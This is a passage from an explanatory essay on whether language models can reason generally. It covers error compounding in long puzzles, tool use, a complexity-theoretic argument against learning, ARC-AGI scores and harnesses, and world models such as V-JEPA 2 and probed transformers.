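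Newer models solve harder puzzles. Utsho, Ameen and colleagues gave six models nine puzzles in *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026). GPT-5 Pro solved every level of a logic puzzle that most of the other models failed from the third level on, and Gemini 3 Pro was one of two models to pass the fourth level of the Tower of Hanoi. But all six failed the hardest water-jug problems, and models that did well on one puzzle did not necessarily do well on another. The study mostly reports a pass or a fail at each level, so it shows only roughly where each model starts to fail. *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (2026) reports that a reasoning model kept finding the shortest plans for one family of block-stacking problems at sizes where conventional planning programs failed.

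### Small errors over many steps

Utsho and colleagues treat a sudden collapse as a sign of pattern matching because they expect a model following a real algorithm to get worse gradually. The arithmetic does not support that expectation. Suppose a model knows the right method for the Tower of Hanoi but makes a random slip on 1% of its moves.

| Disks | Moves | Chance of no slip |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% |
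| 6 | 63 | 53% |
| 7 | 127 | 28% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% |
| 9 | 511 | 0.6% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.003% |

Accuracy falls from respectable to almost nothing within a span of four disks, at about the same number of disks where the models of 2025 collapsed. The shape of the curve therefore doesn't show whether a model lacks the rule or makes mistakes applying it.

Random slips don't fully explain these failures, though. DeepSeek-R1 collapsed slightly earlier when Shojaee and colleagues removed the randomness from its choice of tokens. Claude also went wrong before move 50 with twelve disks, although it made more than 100 correct moves with ten.

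The same arithmetic is the basis of a well-known argument that LLMs can never do long tasks. If each step fails independently with probability 1%, an answer of *T* steps is entirely right with probability 0.99ᵀ, which is 37% for 100 steps and about 1 in 23,000 for 1,000. *Intrinsic Stability Limits of Autoregressive Reasoning* (2026) similarly proposes that long reasoning may fail because step-by-step generation is unstable, whatever the task.

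The formula assumes that errors are never corrected, but a model can reread its work and fix them. If it fixes 99 of every 100 errors, the remaining error rate is 0.01% per step, and it has a 90% chance of completing 1,000 steps correctly. Voting also helps if errors are independent. Taking a majority vote among three separate attempts at each step gives a 74% chance of completing 1,000 steps correctly, and using five attempts gives a 99% chance. In *Solving a million-step LLM task with zero errors*, Meyerson and colleagues (2025) divided the Tower of Hanoi into single moves and used a separate vote for each.

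The other weak assumption is that errors are independent, and actual results can be worse than the formula predicts. Pushkin and Abbé (2026) found in *LEAD* that errors in Checker Jumping cluster on a few hard steps, where a model may be wrong more than half the time. On such a step, more votes make the wrong answer more likely to win. GPT-5.2 never solved the puzzle with 15 pieces a side when each move was chosen by vote, even though the prompt contained the winning strategy.

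To fix this, they had the model predict eight moves ahead whenever its votes disagreed, starting both from the current position and from the one before, and then counted votes across the overlapping predictions. This helps because a bad move tends to become apparent a few moves later. With this addition, GPT-5.2 solved the 15-piece puzzle in every run and a puzzle with 17 pieces a side, which takes 323 moves, in 80% of runs. The hard steps also differed from model to model, so one model might be able to check another.

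Errors compound over a long task, but this does not set a fixed limit on how long a task a model can complete. How far it gets depends on whether its mistakes become visible while it can still undo them. A crash makes a programming mistake obvious, but a model may reread its own legal argument many times without noticing a false premise.

### Handing the steps to a program

Koplow, Galanti and Poggio (2026), in *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning*, tested more recent models on a task they could not have memorized. Each example is a row of bits with a label produced by a hidden formula made of many small terms. A term is true if its own switch bit and three other bits are all 1, and the label depends on whether the number of true terms is odd. The model receives the terms found so far and 32 new examples, and has to find the next term. It must first cancel out the effect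 of the terms it already knows, which takes around 2,000 small checks when there are 127 known terms and about half of them are switched on in each row.

With 15 known terms, GPT-5.6 Sol was right in all ten trials and Claude Opus 4.8 in six. With 127 terms, each was right in 3 of 100 trials. With 255, Sol was right once in 100 trials and Opus never, which is no better than guessing. Both models failed even though they could reason at length before answering, which in theory lets transformers overcome such failures.

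Letting the models write and run code changed the result almost completely. With 127 known terms, Sol got 50 out of 50 and Opus got 49. With 255, Sol got 44 and Opus got 49, and four of Sol's six failures were server errors. Further trials with smaller models showed that the benefit came from running the code. After a model had solved one step with a program, Koplow and colleagues left the program in view but did not let the model run anything on the next step, and accuracy fell to chance.

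As with saved notes, whether writing a program and having an interpreter run it counts as success depends on the definition of general intelligence. Shojaee and colleagues ask what the model can do unaided, and there the results are discouraging. Marcus could also claim some credit, since a network that writes programs for an interpreter to run is already a simple neurosymbolic system. The network still relies on its learned representations to determine what the program should do. The method also needs a task that someone can put into code, and an editor's rule about what makes a good opening is harder to code than a rule about a row of bits.

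### A proof that learning cannot work

In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024), Iris van Rooij, Olivia Guest and colleagues made the much broader claim that producing human-like cognition by learning from data is computationally intractable. By this they meant that the resources it takes grow so fast with the size of the problem that no realistic computer could do it.

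In their proof, van Rooij and colleagues imagine an engineer who can use any learning method, present or future, and draw as many examples of human behaviour as she has time to process. She must produce, in a feasible amount of time, a program that responds to situations as a person might. The program only has to do so somewhat more often than chance. The researchers show that a method that always achieved this could also solve problems that computer scientists believe are intractable. If that belief is right, no such method exists.

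Michael Guerzhoy objected in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that Achieving AGI Using Machine Learning is Intractable* (2024) that the proof relies on an unjustified assumption about the data. The proof allows the examples to follow almost any pattern, including patterns that nobody could learn. An engineer only needs a method that works on the behaviour people actually produce, which may be far more regular. Finding the shortest route through a set of cities is intractable in the same worst-case sense, but delivery companies still routinely plan good routes.

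The proof would also rule out too much, because its reasoning is not specific to cognition. If the labels on pictures could follow any pattern at all, the same reasoning would rule out learning to recognize objects, which deep networks do well.

Guerzhoy sees two barriers to repairing the proof. Someone would have to define "human-like" precisely enough to say which patterns human behaviour contains. They would also have to account for the biases of a particular learning system, such as the one convolution builds in, because these biases determine which patterns the system learns easily.

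## Solving unfamiliar tasks: the ARC tests

Most of the puzzles in the last section came with their rules, but general intelligence also involves working out rules that nobody has stated. François Chollet designed the best-known tests of this ability, the ARC series, and LLMs did badly on the first of them for about five years. By November 2026 the best models had nearly perfect scores on all three versions, so the dispute is now about what the scores mean.

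### Skill and intelligence

In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019) argued that skill at a task is poor evidence of intelligence. Developers can give a system as much skill as they like by building in knowledge or training on unlimited data, and the result may be useless for anything else. People reasonably assume that a human chess champion is intelligent, because nobody is born knowing chess and a person can only get that good by using a general ability to learn. A chess program's skill doesn't support the same conclusion, because it reflects the intelligence of the people who made the program.

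Chollet defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. Leaving out the weights he gives to different tasks and levels of skill, his formula amounts to

intelligence = average over tasks of [ generalization difficulty / (priors + experience) ]

Priors are the information the system has about the task at the start, and experience is the information it gains while learning. Generalization difficulty is how much of the solution it has to work out beyond what that experience contains.

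*On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a reply in the form of a dialogue, accepts that learning efficiently is a sign of intelligence but doubts that everything people mean by intelligence reduces to it. Chollet's measure is also hard to apply to an LLM trained on much of the internet, because nobody knows how to add up the model's relevant priors and experience. To get around this, Chollet designed tasks in which outside knowledge should not help.

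### A worked task

Each task in the original test typically shows three pairs of coloured grids. The solver must find the rule that turns each input into its output, then apply it to a new input. The task below is invented and simpler than most real ones. Zero means an empty cell, other digits are colours, and slashes separate the rows from top to bottom.

| | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstration 1 | 0 3 0 / 0 0 0 / 2 0 0 | 0 0 0 / 0 0 0 / 2 3 0 |
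| Demonstration 2 | 0 5 0 / 0 0 0 / 0 3 0 | 0 0 0 / 0 5 0 / 0 3 0 |
| Test | 4 0 0 / 0 0 6 / 4 0 0 | ? |

The first demonstration fits several rules, such as "move every coloured cell to the bottom row" or "move colour 3 down two rows". The second rules out both, because the 5 drops only one row and lands on top of the 3, which doesn't move. "Coloured cells fall until they reach the floor or another cell" fits both demonstrations and gives 0 0 0 / 4 0 0 / 4 0 6 for the test. Random guessing is almost certain to fail, because a grid of nine cells and ten colours has a billion possible outputs and the solver gets two attempts.

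The solver also has to assume that colours 4 and 6, which never appeared in the demonstrations, fall like the others, and that a cell is still the same object after it moves. Chollet calls this sort of background Core Knowledge. It covers objects, simple geometry and small numbers, and children generally have it by age four. Every task follows a different rule, so remembering the answers to old ones should not help.

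### From grids to games

ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, has the same format as the original set, now called ARC-AGI-1, but its tasks combine several rules or apply them in sequence. People take about 300 seconds per task on average, compared with 30 for ARC-AGI-1.

The third version replaced the grid puzzles with games. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that each game takes place on a grid of 64 by 64 cells, and the player gets no instructions or stated goal. The player can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell, and has to discover what these actions do and what counts as winning. Each game has at least six levels. The first is easy, and later ones combine what the player should have learned earlier. *Schema* (2026) reports that 25 of the 135 games are public and 55 are reserved for competitions. ARC Prize uses the other 55, the semi-private set, for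 its official scores.

If people typically need *h* actions to finish a level and the system needs *a*, its score for the level is

(*h* / *a*)²

up to a maximum of 1.15. Suppose that *h* is 20. A system that takes 40 actions gets 25% for the level, and one that takes 200 gets 1%. Later levels count for more. Thinking costs nothing, since only moves in the game count as actions.

The scoring has become slightly easier. At launch, *h* came from the second-best of ten first-time players, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*. ARC Prize now uses the median among players who completed the level. It also reports that people can solve 100% of the games, but this means that at least two untrained people solved each game, not that the average person scores 100%. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026)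 estimates from records of play that the average tester scored 48%. OpenAI benefits from a low figure for people, but the average is bound to be below 100% because players earn nothing for levels they don't finish.

### Refinement loops

The winner of the first ARC competition, in 2020, solved about 20% of the tasks by trying huge numbers of combinations of hand-written operations. LLMs did worse. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) reports that GPT-3 scored 0% and GPT-4o, four years later, scored 5%. In December 2024, OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model, scored 75.7%, and 87.5% with 172 times as much computation. OpenAI had trained o3 on three-quarters of the public training tasks.

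*ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) attributes much of the following year's progress to refinement loops, in which a system repeatedly improves a candidate solution using feedback. On the task above, the system might write a program that moves every coloured cell to the bottom row, run it on the demonstrations, find that the second result is wrong, and revise the program. Some competitors had LLMs write these programs in Python, and one wrote them in plain English.

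Test-time training does something similar with a network's weights. Before answering, the system trains a copy of the network on that task's demonstrations. This helped the winners of the 2025 competition reach 24% on ARC-AGI-2, at 20 cents a task. Reasoning models can also check and revise ideas in text. On one ARC-AGI-1 task, Gemini 3 Pro used 96 tokens of reasoning and Gemini 3 Deep Think used 138,000. The company Poetiq added an external loop around Gemini 3 Pro, which raised its ARC-AGI-2 score from 31% to 54% and its cost from 81 cents to $31 a task.

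On 9 July 2026, GPT-5.6 scored 92.5% on ARC-AGI-2, according to ARC Prize's *Results*. Six months earlier, Chollet and his co-authors had given a reason to be cautious about such scores. They argued that reasoning models are reliable where their training data covers a subject well and their answers can be checked, whereas people can reason about subjects they know little about.

Chollet and colleagues cited a line from Gemini 3 Deep Think's reasoning as part of their evidence. The model had received grids of digits, with no mention of ARC or colours, yet it referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta, the colours ARC uses for them. It had evidently seen plenty of ARC material. A developer can also have a model invent similar tasks, solve them, check the solutions and train on the successful reasoning, until the training data includes something close to almost every task in the test. The researchers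 believed that something like this had happened, though they could not say how much it had helped or whether it was intentional.

Results on the third version support their suspicion about the first two. On the day GPT-5.6 passed 90% on ARC-AGI-2, it scored 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3. In November 2026 Inkling 2 Small, a model from Thinking Machines, scored 96.5% on ARC-AGI-1, 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2 and 2.55% on ARC-AGI-3. A general ability to cope with unfamiliar tasks should have carried over better, although the games in ARC-AGI-3 also require exploring and remembering.

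### Small networks that know only ARC

Some networks do well on ARC without training on anything else. The Tiny Recursive Model has 7 million weights, far fewer than an LLM, and scored 45% on ARC-AGI-1 and 8% on ARC-AGI-2. It keeps a draft answer and a separate internal vector. In each round, it updates the vector several times and then uses it to revise the draft, for up to 16 rounds. CompressARC has only 76,000 weights and starts from random weights on every puzzle. It searches for the shortest description of the puzzle it can find, takes about 20 minutes per puzzle on one consumer graphics card, and solves 20% of ARC-AGI-1.

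In September 2026 the technology company Cognizant reported a better result in *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026). Its transformer has 75 million weights and was trained only on ARC data. Training and generating the answers took a little over four hours on one processor. Part of the improvement came from training the model to predict four cells ahead, since predicting one cell at a time gave about 70%. On ARC-AGI-2 it scored only 17%.

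These networks learn each rule from a handful of examples, but their designers gave them a good deal of help, so they are weaker evidence than they seem against the view that deep learning always needs huge amounts of data. *What Limits Recursive Reasoning Models* (2026) describes the standard procedure for networks like the Tiny Recursive Model. Researchers turn every puzzle into 1,000 variants by rotating, reflecting and recolouring its grids. They also train on the demonstrations from the test puzzles, so the network absorbs each rule into its weights and doesn't see the demonstrations again when it answers. The network in *Structured Sparse Memory for Recurrent Reasoning* (2026) also had 1,000 computer-generated pairs for each task in a synthetic training set. Cognizant gave every cell its row and column coordinates, because a transformer otherwise receives the grid as one long string.

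All of this is legitimate engineering, but it counts as priors or experience in Chollet's formula. The rotations and recolourings build in the assumption that orientation and colour rarely matter, which is part of the knowledge a solver is meant to bring to the test. These results also limit what an ARC-AGI-1 score can prove, because a network trained only on coloured grids can get 76% and is plainly not generally intelligent.

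### Two harnesses

ARC-AGI-3 scores rose much faster than those on the earlier versions. The scores below are for the semi-private games. The March score, which The Decoder reported as the best at launch, is based on the original, stricter scoring.

| Date in 2026 | Model | Harness | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | Standard | 0.37% |
| 9 July | GPT-5.6 Sol | Standard | 7.8% |
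| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 | Standard | 30.2% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | Standard | 62.7% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | Provider Adapter | 99.9% |
| 13 October | Gemini 4 Argon | Not stated | 97.5% |
| 9 November | Claude Fable 5.2 | Not stated | 97.7% |
| 10 November | Gemini 4 Carbon | Not stated | 99.1% |
| 17 November | GPT-6.2 (Astra and Sol) | Not stated | 100.0% |

ARC Prize lists GPT-6 by its Provider Adapter score, so the October and November figures probably come from that harness too.

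OpenAI could not understand why GPT-5.6 Sol did so badly, so in July it examined the standard harness, the software around a model that manages its prompts, notes and memory. The harness threw away the model's private reasoning after each action. The model could still see its past moves and some brief notes, but it had to work out the game afresh every turn. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest parts.

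OpenAI turned on two settings that it uses in its own products. Retained reasoning keeps the model's private reasoning from one action to the next, and compaction summarizes the older part of a long session that would otherwise be lost. With both on, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote a sixth as many tokens.

Chollet broadly accepted the point. In The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he says a harness is off limits if it was built to solve the games or contains knowledge of their format, but general settings available to every customer are fair. ARC Prize now reports a second set of scores from its Provider Adapter harness, which lets a model use its maker's memory features. For Astra, these are retained reasoning and compaction.

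Changing the harness affects the score more than changing the model's reasoning effort. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra scored 96.7% in the adapter with its reasoning effort set to "none", 34 points above its best score in the standard harness. The article also warns against comparing Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, as many reports did, because the two scores come from different harnesses. In the standard harness, Astra's 62.7% is still eight times Sol's 7.8%, an improvement made in two months. Scores from before June are not strictly comparable with later ones either, because ARC Prize reworded the standard prompt that month to invite models to carry notes forward and, to save money, did not retest the six models it had already scored.

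Astra's weights were the same in both harnesses. So in a game lasting a few hundred actions, a better record of the session raised its score from middling to nearly perfect without any learning in the weights. A job lasting months would be a harder test of that approach.

### How models play

ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* describes what went wrong in 160 replays from GPT-5.5, which scored 0.43%, and Claude Opus 4.7, which scored 0.18%. Most often, a model identified what an action did but never used this to work out how the game worked. In one game, the player has to turn a container and dip it in paint to copy a pattern. By its sixth action, Opus had identified that one key turned the container and another poured or dipped paint, but it never combined the two.

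The models also mistook new games for old ones. GPT-5.5 treated a game about combining keys as Breakout and wasted its actions testing that idea. Models also sometimes won a level without understanding it. Opus finished the first level of one game in 37 actions despite wrongly believing that a click teleported its character. The second level required pushing and matching shapes, but Opus kept its mistaken theory and never recovered.

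About two months later, Sol was making different mistakes. Alberto, who writes the newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge, summarizes ARC Prize's account in *OpenAI GPT-5.6*. Sol nearly always worked out what the pieces did and became the first leading model to complete a verified game. It failed when it had to combine what it had learned into a long plan.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes a model that wrote down the rules of each game in a compact notation of its own. One plan reads "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", where 8 and 10 are the colours of two mechanisms. Other notes record the positions of controls, or the turn number with the player's location and direction. Earlier models also kept notes, but Astra's were more precise and held more information.

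In the Provider Adapter harness, Astra at its highest reasoning setting used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer on average. ARC Prize had tested about 500 members of the public, none chosen for skill at puzzles. It had expected machines to keep using more actions than people even after they could finish the games, because it thought machines would need to explore far more. But once a leading model understands a game, it generally plays about as efficiently as a person or better.

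The run in which Astra scored 99.9% cost $18,817, or about $340 for each of the 55 games, while ARC Prize paid its human players roughly $13 per game before bonuses.

ARC Prize also tried Astra in PRO-LONG, a harness that lets a model run its own code. Astra built a small set of tools for each game. For a maze with guards, it first wrote a program to find routes. It then added one for combat when it met the guards, another to predict how patrols would move, and a fourth to check its predictions against what happened. Human players had no such tools, so these runs are weak evidence of how Astra compares with people. But Astra did test its model of a game against the evidence, which Opus 4.7 had failed to do.

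The harness may have caused some of the earlier failures, because a model that loses its reasoning after every move will struggle to build up a theory. But Astra reached 62.7% in the standard harness too, so most of the improvement since the spring must come from the model.

### What a near-perfect score means

The simplest reading of the result is that Astra can really adapt to unfamiliar situations. When the best models scored below 1%, Chollet told Fast Company that any rapid improvement would be real progress towards AGI, according to Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives*. The semi-private games are unpublished, and ARC Prize checked that each was new. It considered two games too similar if a single program could solve both and was less than half as long as two separate solutions.

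An experiment with Duke University, reported by The Decoder, also suggests that tricks for particular games don't work on others. Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a game it knew, with a harness made by hand for that game, but 0% on an unfamiliar one. A model that does well on 55 hidden games must have learned something more general.

However, Astra could have learned this by practising on similar games. Developers have 25 public games to imitate and could generate thousands more, much as Chollet and his colleagues suspected they had done for earlier versions of the test. A reader commenting on Alberto's article in July predicted this. ARC Prize's report on Astra does not discuss its training data.

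Chollet's 2019 formula for intelligence divides by everything a system knew beforehand as well as what it takes in during the task, whereas ARC-AGI-3 counts only actions in the game. Astra may need half as many actions as a person, but it has had far more preparation. Limiting the games to Core Knowledge is meant to make preparation irrelevant, but it doesn't if a model has practised working out small grid games. Astra's score is therefore strong evidence that it learns quickly from new experience of this kind, but much weaker evidence of intelligence as Chollet defined it.

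One could separate the two explanations by giving Astra equally difficult tasks in a form that no developer had reason to train for. If its advantage over people disappeared, practice would be the better explanation. *PotARCin* (2026) uses ARC-AGI-1 for a related test of whether a model that produces the right grid can reuse the rule in closely related problems.

The test is also narrower than its name suggests. The games wait for the player to move, the same action always has the same effect, and every level has a definite end. ARC Prize acknowledges these limits and does not claim that Astra is AGI. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports another complaint, that the 99.9% score depended on proprietary software unavailable to rival developers. That complaint is less persuasive, because retained reasoning and compaction contain no information about the games, and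 other companies' models have since scored above 97%.

Chollet's position has shifted as results have come in. In the 2025 edition of his textbook, *Deep Learning with Python*, he described a trained network as a static database that can retrieve and blend what it has stored but is helpless with anything that has no direct equivalent in its training data. The ARC-AGI-3 paper, which lists him as the benchmark's designer, limits that criticism to LLMs that answer without reasoning first. It says reasoning models have some real fluid intelligence, the ability to solve new kinds of problem, but depend on knowledge of the subject. After Astra, ARC Prize wrote of "meaningful progress towards generalization" in a post that Chollet reviewed.

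The textbook's claim is now hard to defend for a network that can reason and keep a record of what it has tried. It is still unclear whether such systems are limited to subjects their training covers, and a game made only of Core Knowledge is a poor way to find out. In December 2024 Chollet suggested that AGI will have arrived when nobody can create tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI. ARC Prize is now considering how to test AI systems for open-ended innovation and self-improvement, and most people would not find either easy.

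## World models, causes and planning

To win an unfamiliar ARC game, a player has to work out what each key does and then use that knowledge to plan. Researchers call such knowledge a world model. LeCun argues that LLMs have no adequate model of the physical world, and that training on text will never give them one.

### Planning with a world model

A world model is a function that takes the state of a situation and an action, and returns the next state:

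next state = *f*(state, action)

An agent with such a function can test actions without taking them. Suppose a robot's gripper is 10 cm to the left of a cup. The planner picks four moves at random: 4 cm to the left, and 3, 7 and 12 cm to the right. The function predicts that these would leave the gripper 14, 7, 3 and 2 cm from the cup. The planner keeps the two best moves, picks new candidates around their average of 9.5 cm, and after a few rounds settles near 10 cm. To plan several moves ahead, the planner feeds each predicted state back into *f* and compares the final prediction with the goal. It usually carries out only the first move, then checks the real result and plans again, which limits the harm from errors in *f*.

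An agent can also act well without a world model. It can learn a policy, a direct mapping from states to actions, by imitating people or by pursuing rewards. A policy is faster to use, but it may help little with a goal it was not trained for. A world model works with any goal the agent can compare with a predicted state.

### LeCun's case against text

LeCun restated his position in Seoul in October 2026, according to IT之家's *“AI教父”杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界* (2026), a Chinese report based on The Korea Herald. He said that no robot can do a task without training for it. He also said that nobody has built a Level 5 self-driving car, one that can drive anywhere in any conditions, even though any teenager can learn to drive with a few hours' practice. He accepts that LLMs are excellent at programming and mathematics, which he says involve predictable sequences, but argues that most information in the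 real world is much harder to predict.

He had made a broader claim at the February summit in India. Hindustan Times quotes him as saying that agents cannot exist without predicting the consequences of their actions, "and LLMs cannot do this". He added that no robot can yet do what a cat can do.

The broader claim goes too far, because people can describe both a situation and an action in words, and a model that continues the description with the outcome is computing a rough version of *f*. If a prompt says that somebody pushes a full glass off a table, any recent LLM will predict broken glass and a wet floor. The question is how accurate such predictions are, especially in situations that nobody has written about.

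The robot and driving examples are also weaker than they sound. Nobody has built a robot with a cat's abilities by any method, including LeCun's. Waymo's software was trained on driving data and still needed far more practice than a learner driver, so a lack of non-text training cannot explain the difference.

LeCun left Meta in November 2025 and founded AMI Labs (Advanced Machine Intelligence) to pursue his alternative. The News International's *Yann LeCun's 'world model' AI vision challenges LLM road to superintelligence* reports that he raised $1.03 billion from investors including Bezos Expeditions. He wants to work with companies in manufacturing, robotics and biomedicine, and eventually to build a "universal world model", but he gave no date for a first release. Dina (2026), in *A toddler beats ChatGPT*, calls the money a seed round, a start-up's earliest major funding. The investment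 shows confidence in LeCun but is not evidence that the method works.

### Seeing and doing

The computer scientist Judea Pearl makes a separate argument, based on the distinction between seeing something happen and making it happen. Suppose a barometer's needle drops on 30% of days. Storms follow on 80% of those days and on 10% of the others, so storms follow on 0.3 × 80% + 0.7 × 10% = 31% of all days. Air pressure moves the needle and also affects the weather, so if someone pushes the needle down by hand, a storm still follows only 31% of the time. If the needle caused the weather, pushing it down would bring a storm 80% of the time.

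Pearl writes the probability of a storm when a barometer's needle is observed to be down as P(storm | needle down), and the probability of a storm when someone pushes the needle down as P(storm | do(needle down)). The same records of needles and storms could be explained by the needle causing storms or by low air pressure both moving the needle and bringing storms. More records of the same kind cannot show which explanation is right unless the observer already has some assumptions about what causes what.

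In *Why We Need World Models for AGI*, Alaswad, Alrahhal and colleagues (2026) apply this to LLMs, which learn from a fixed body of text and so mostly by observing rather than acting. They argue that a world model has an advantage because the action is a separate input to *f*.

Unlike a log of barometer readings, text also describes the effects of people's actions, in clinical trials, repair manuals and programmers' notes about which change fixed a bug. If the log also listed the days on which someone had pushed the needle down, a reader could learn that pushing it does not change the weather. People learn most of what they know about medicine in this way, without running a trial themselves. Models can now run experiments too, as when a programming agent changes a line of code and reruns the tests to see the result.

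Pearl's distinction still matters where the records are sparse. They cover only what people have tried and written down, and people usually have reasons for acting, which can distort the results. If doctors give the strongest drug to the sickest patients, for example, the drug may appear to kill them. World models trained on passive observation rather than text can also mistake correlations for causes, as Alaswad and colleagues acknowledge, and LeCun's own method starts with a great deal of passive observation.

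### Predicting what matters in a video

LeCun's method is the joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. It learns by predicting a representation of each hidden part of a picture or video, without generating its pixels.

Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025), in *V-JEPA 2*, a project at Meta that included LeCun, used the following procedure. Software cuts a video clip into small blocks, each two frames long and 16 pixels square, and removes some of them. A network called the encoder turns the remaining blocks into vectors. A second network, the predictor, receives these vectors along with markers for the positions of the missing blocks, and predicts a vector for each one. A copy of the encoder processes the whole clip to provide the right answers. The loss adds up the differences at the hidden positions:

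*L* = | *P*(*E*(visible blocks), hidden positions) − *E*′(whole clip) |

*E* is the encoder, *P* the predictor and *E*′ the copy. The encoder could minimise this loss by giving every block the same vector. The predictor would then always be right, but the representation would be useless, a failure called collapse. To make collapse less likely, gradient descent adjusts only *E* and *P*. The weights of *E*′ are a slow-moving average of the weights of *E*, so training moves the predictions towards the targets and changes the targets only indirectly. Collapse is still possible, because a constant vector would still give zero loss.

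A JEPA predicts vectors because much of a scene is unpredictable. A model that produces pixels must predict the position of every leaf on a tree, while a JEPA can leave out the leaves and represent the path of a ball in front of them. LeCun argues that generating the data directly works for language because words are discrete, but fails for continuous, noisy signals. *World Models* (2026), a survey that covers the JEPA line up to V-JEPA 2, reports that predicting representations also took much less computation than reconstructing hidden parts of still images.

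Assran and colleagues trained V-JEPA 2 on more than a million hours of internet video, with no record of anybody's actions. They then froze the encoder and trained a new predictor on less than 62 hours of video of a robot arm, along with the arm's position in each frame. The new predictor takes the current frame's vectors and an arm movement, and predicts the next frame's vectors. This makes it a world model in the strict sense. A person supplies a picture of the goal, and the system plans much as in the gripper example, with 800 candidate movements in each of ten rounds.

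The team tested it on arms in two laboratories that did not appear in the training data. The table gives success rates in the second laboratory, over ten trials per task. Octo is a policy that imitates demonstrations. Cosmos, from Nvidia, is a world model that generates video.

| Task | V-JEPA 2 | Octo | Cosmos |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100% | 100% | 80% |
| Grasp a cup | 60% | 10% | 0% |
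| Grasp a box | 20% | 0% | 20% |
| Pick up and place a cup | 80% | 10% | 0% |
| Pick up and place a box | 50% | 10% | 0% |

Results in the first laboratory were similar or better. With ten trials, a difference of 10 points is a single success, but the gaps on picking and placing are too large to be chance. Cosmos also took four minutes to choose each movement, while V-JEPA 2 took 16 seconds and considered ten times as many candidates, so Cosmos was about 150 times slower per candidate. The comparison may favour V-JEPA 2, because V-JEPA 2's developers adapted Cosmos to the task themselves and knew of no earlier attempt to control a robot with it.

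For picking and placing, the researchers also gave V-JEPA 2 pictures of two intermediate stages, the object in the gripper and the object near its destination. The system switched from one picture to the next on a fixed schedule, so the researchers had done the longer-range planning themselves. Without such help, prediction errors accumulate with each step and the number of possible plans grows exponentially. The researchers also had to try several camera positions before finding one that worked well.

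The 62 hours of robot video are relevant to Pearl's argument because people were operating the arm by remote control. V-JEPA 2 therefore learned the effects of actions from a record of what others had done, without needing to experiment. If such records are enough for a robot arm, it is hard to argue that written records of interventions are useless in principle.

### World models that generate video

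Other developers still favour generative world models, such as Google DeepMind's Genie 3, which generates scenes that a user can move through. People can spot a model's mistakes more easily in a scene than in a list of vectors, and they can use the scenes to train or test other systems.

The Dreamer systems, as Alaswad and colleagues describe them, learn a compressed model of how an environment changes and then practise inside its predictions. This produces a policy that can act without a lengthy search at every step. Assran and colleagues suggest adding something similar to V-JEPA 2 to reduce its planning time. However, an agent that practises this way may exploit errors in the model and learn actions that work only in its predictions.

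### Othello boards and taxi routes

A network trained only to continue sequences might still develop a world model. Kenneth Li and colleagues tested this by training transformers on lists of Othello moves, without giving them the board positions. The networks nearly always predicted legal moves, and a probe could recover the state of the board from their internal vectors.

Counting legal moves can be misleading, though. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes a version of Connect Four with seven columns and 1,000 rows, in which play continues until the board is full. A program that has no information about the board and picks columns at random makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions, because columns are rarely full.

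They proposed a stricter test. If two sequences of moves lead to the same position, a model of the game should allow the same continuations after both. An Othello network trained on computer-generated games did well. A network trained on championship games failed for most pairs of openings, and it quickly broke down when the researchers forced it to make unusual moves.

Their main example was Manhattan, represented as 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. They trained transformers on the start, destination and turns of simulated taxi rides. One network, trained on shortest routes, found the shortest route between new pairs of points 97% of the time. But when random detours replaced 10% of its turns, only 8% of its routes were valid. Another network, trained on random walks through the city, coped much better with detours but failed the stricter test about half the time. The map the researchers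 reconstructed from its routes had impossible streets that passed over others.

Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, have since looked inside these networks and reached a different conclusion about the one trained on random walks. For 99.6% of intersections, they could identify the taxi's position from the network's internal vectors at least nine times in ten. They then edited the vectors to move the taxi to a neighbouring intersection. For 94% of the intersections they could test, the network's next turn usually suited the new position, so the network was using the map and not just storing it.

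Most of the errors came from the network losing track of its position. It packs thousands of intersections into a few hundred dimensions, and their vectors interfere when the signal for the current position is weak. This happened most on long rides far from the destination, which were rare in training. When Beckmann and colleagues strengthened the correct signal, the share of rides without an illegal turn rose from 91.5% to 97.3%. The reconstructed map had combined these errors into streets that were not in the network's own map.

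The network trained on shortest routes did have a poor map. By the same measure, only 12.7% of intersections could be identified reliably. It had far less training data, but the figure was only 17.1% for another network trained on 1.7 billion tokens of varied near-shortest routes, so the kind of data seems to matter more than the amount. A random walk includes turns that a sensible driver would not take, just as computer-generated Othello games include moves that a champion would not play. Such sequences show what happens after almost any action, so they are closer to a set of experiments. This supports Pearl's emphasis on intervention, but it also shows that plain next-token prediction can produce a usable world model from suitable data.

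The training objective also mattered. Beckmann and colleagues compared two smaller networks, one trained only to predict the next token and one that also had to predict its own next internal state, as a JEPA predicts representations. The second network's internal vectors encoded 94.8% of the tested streets correctly, compared with 81.9% for the first.

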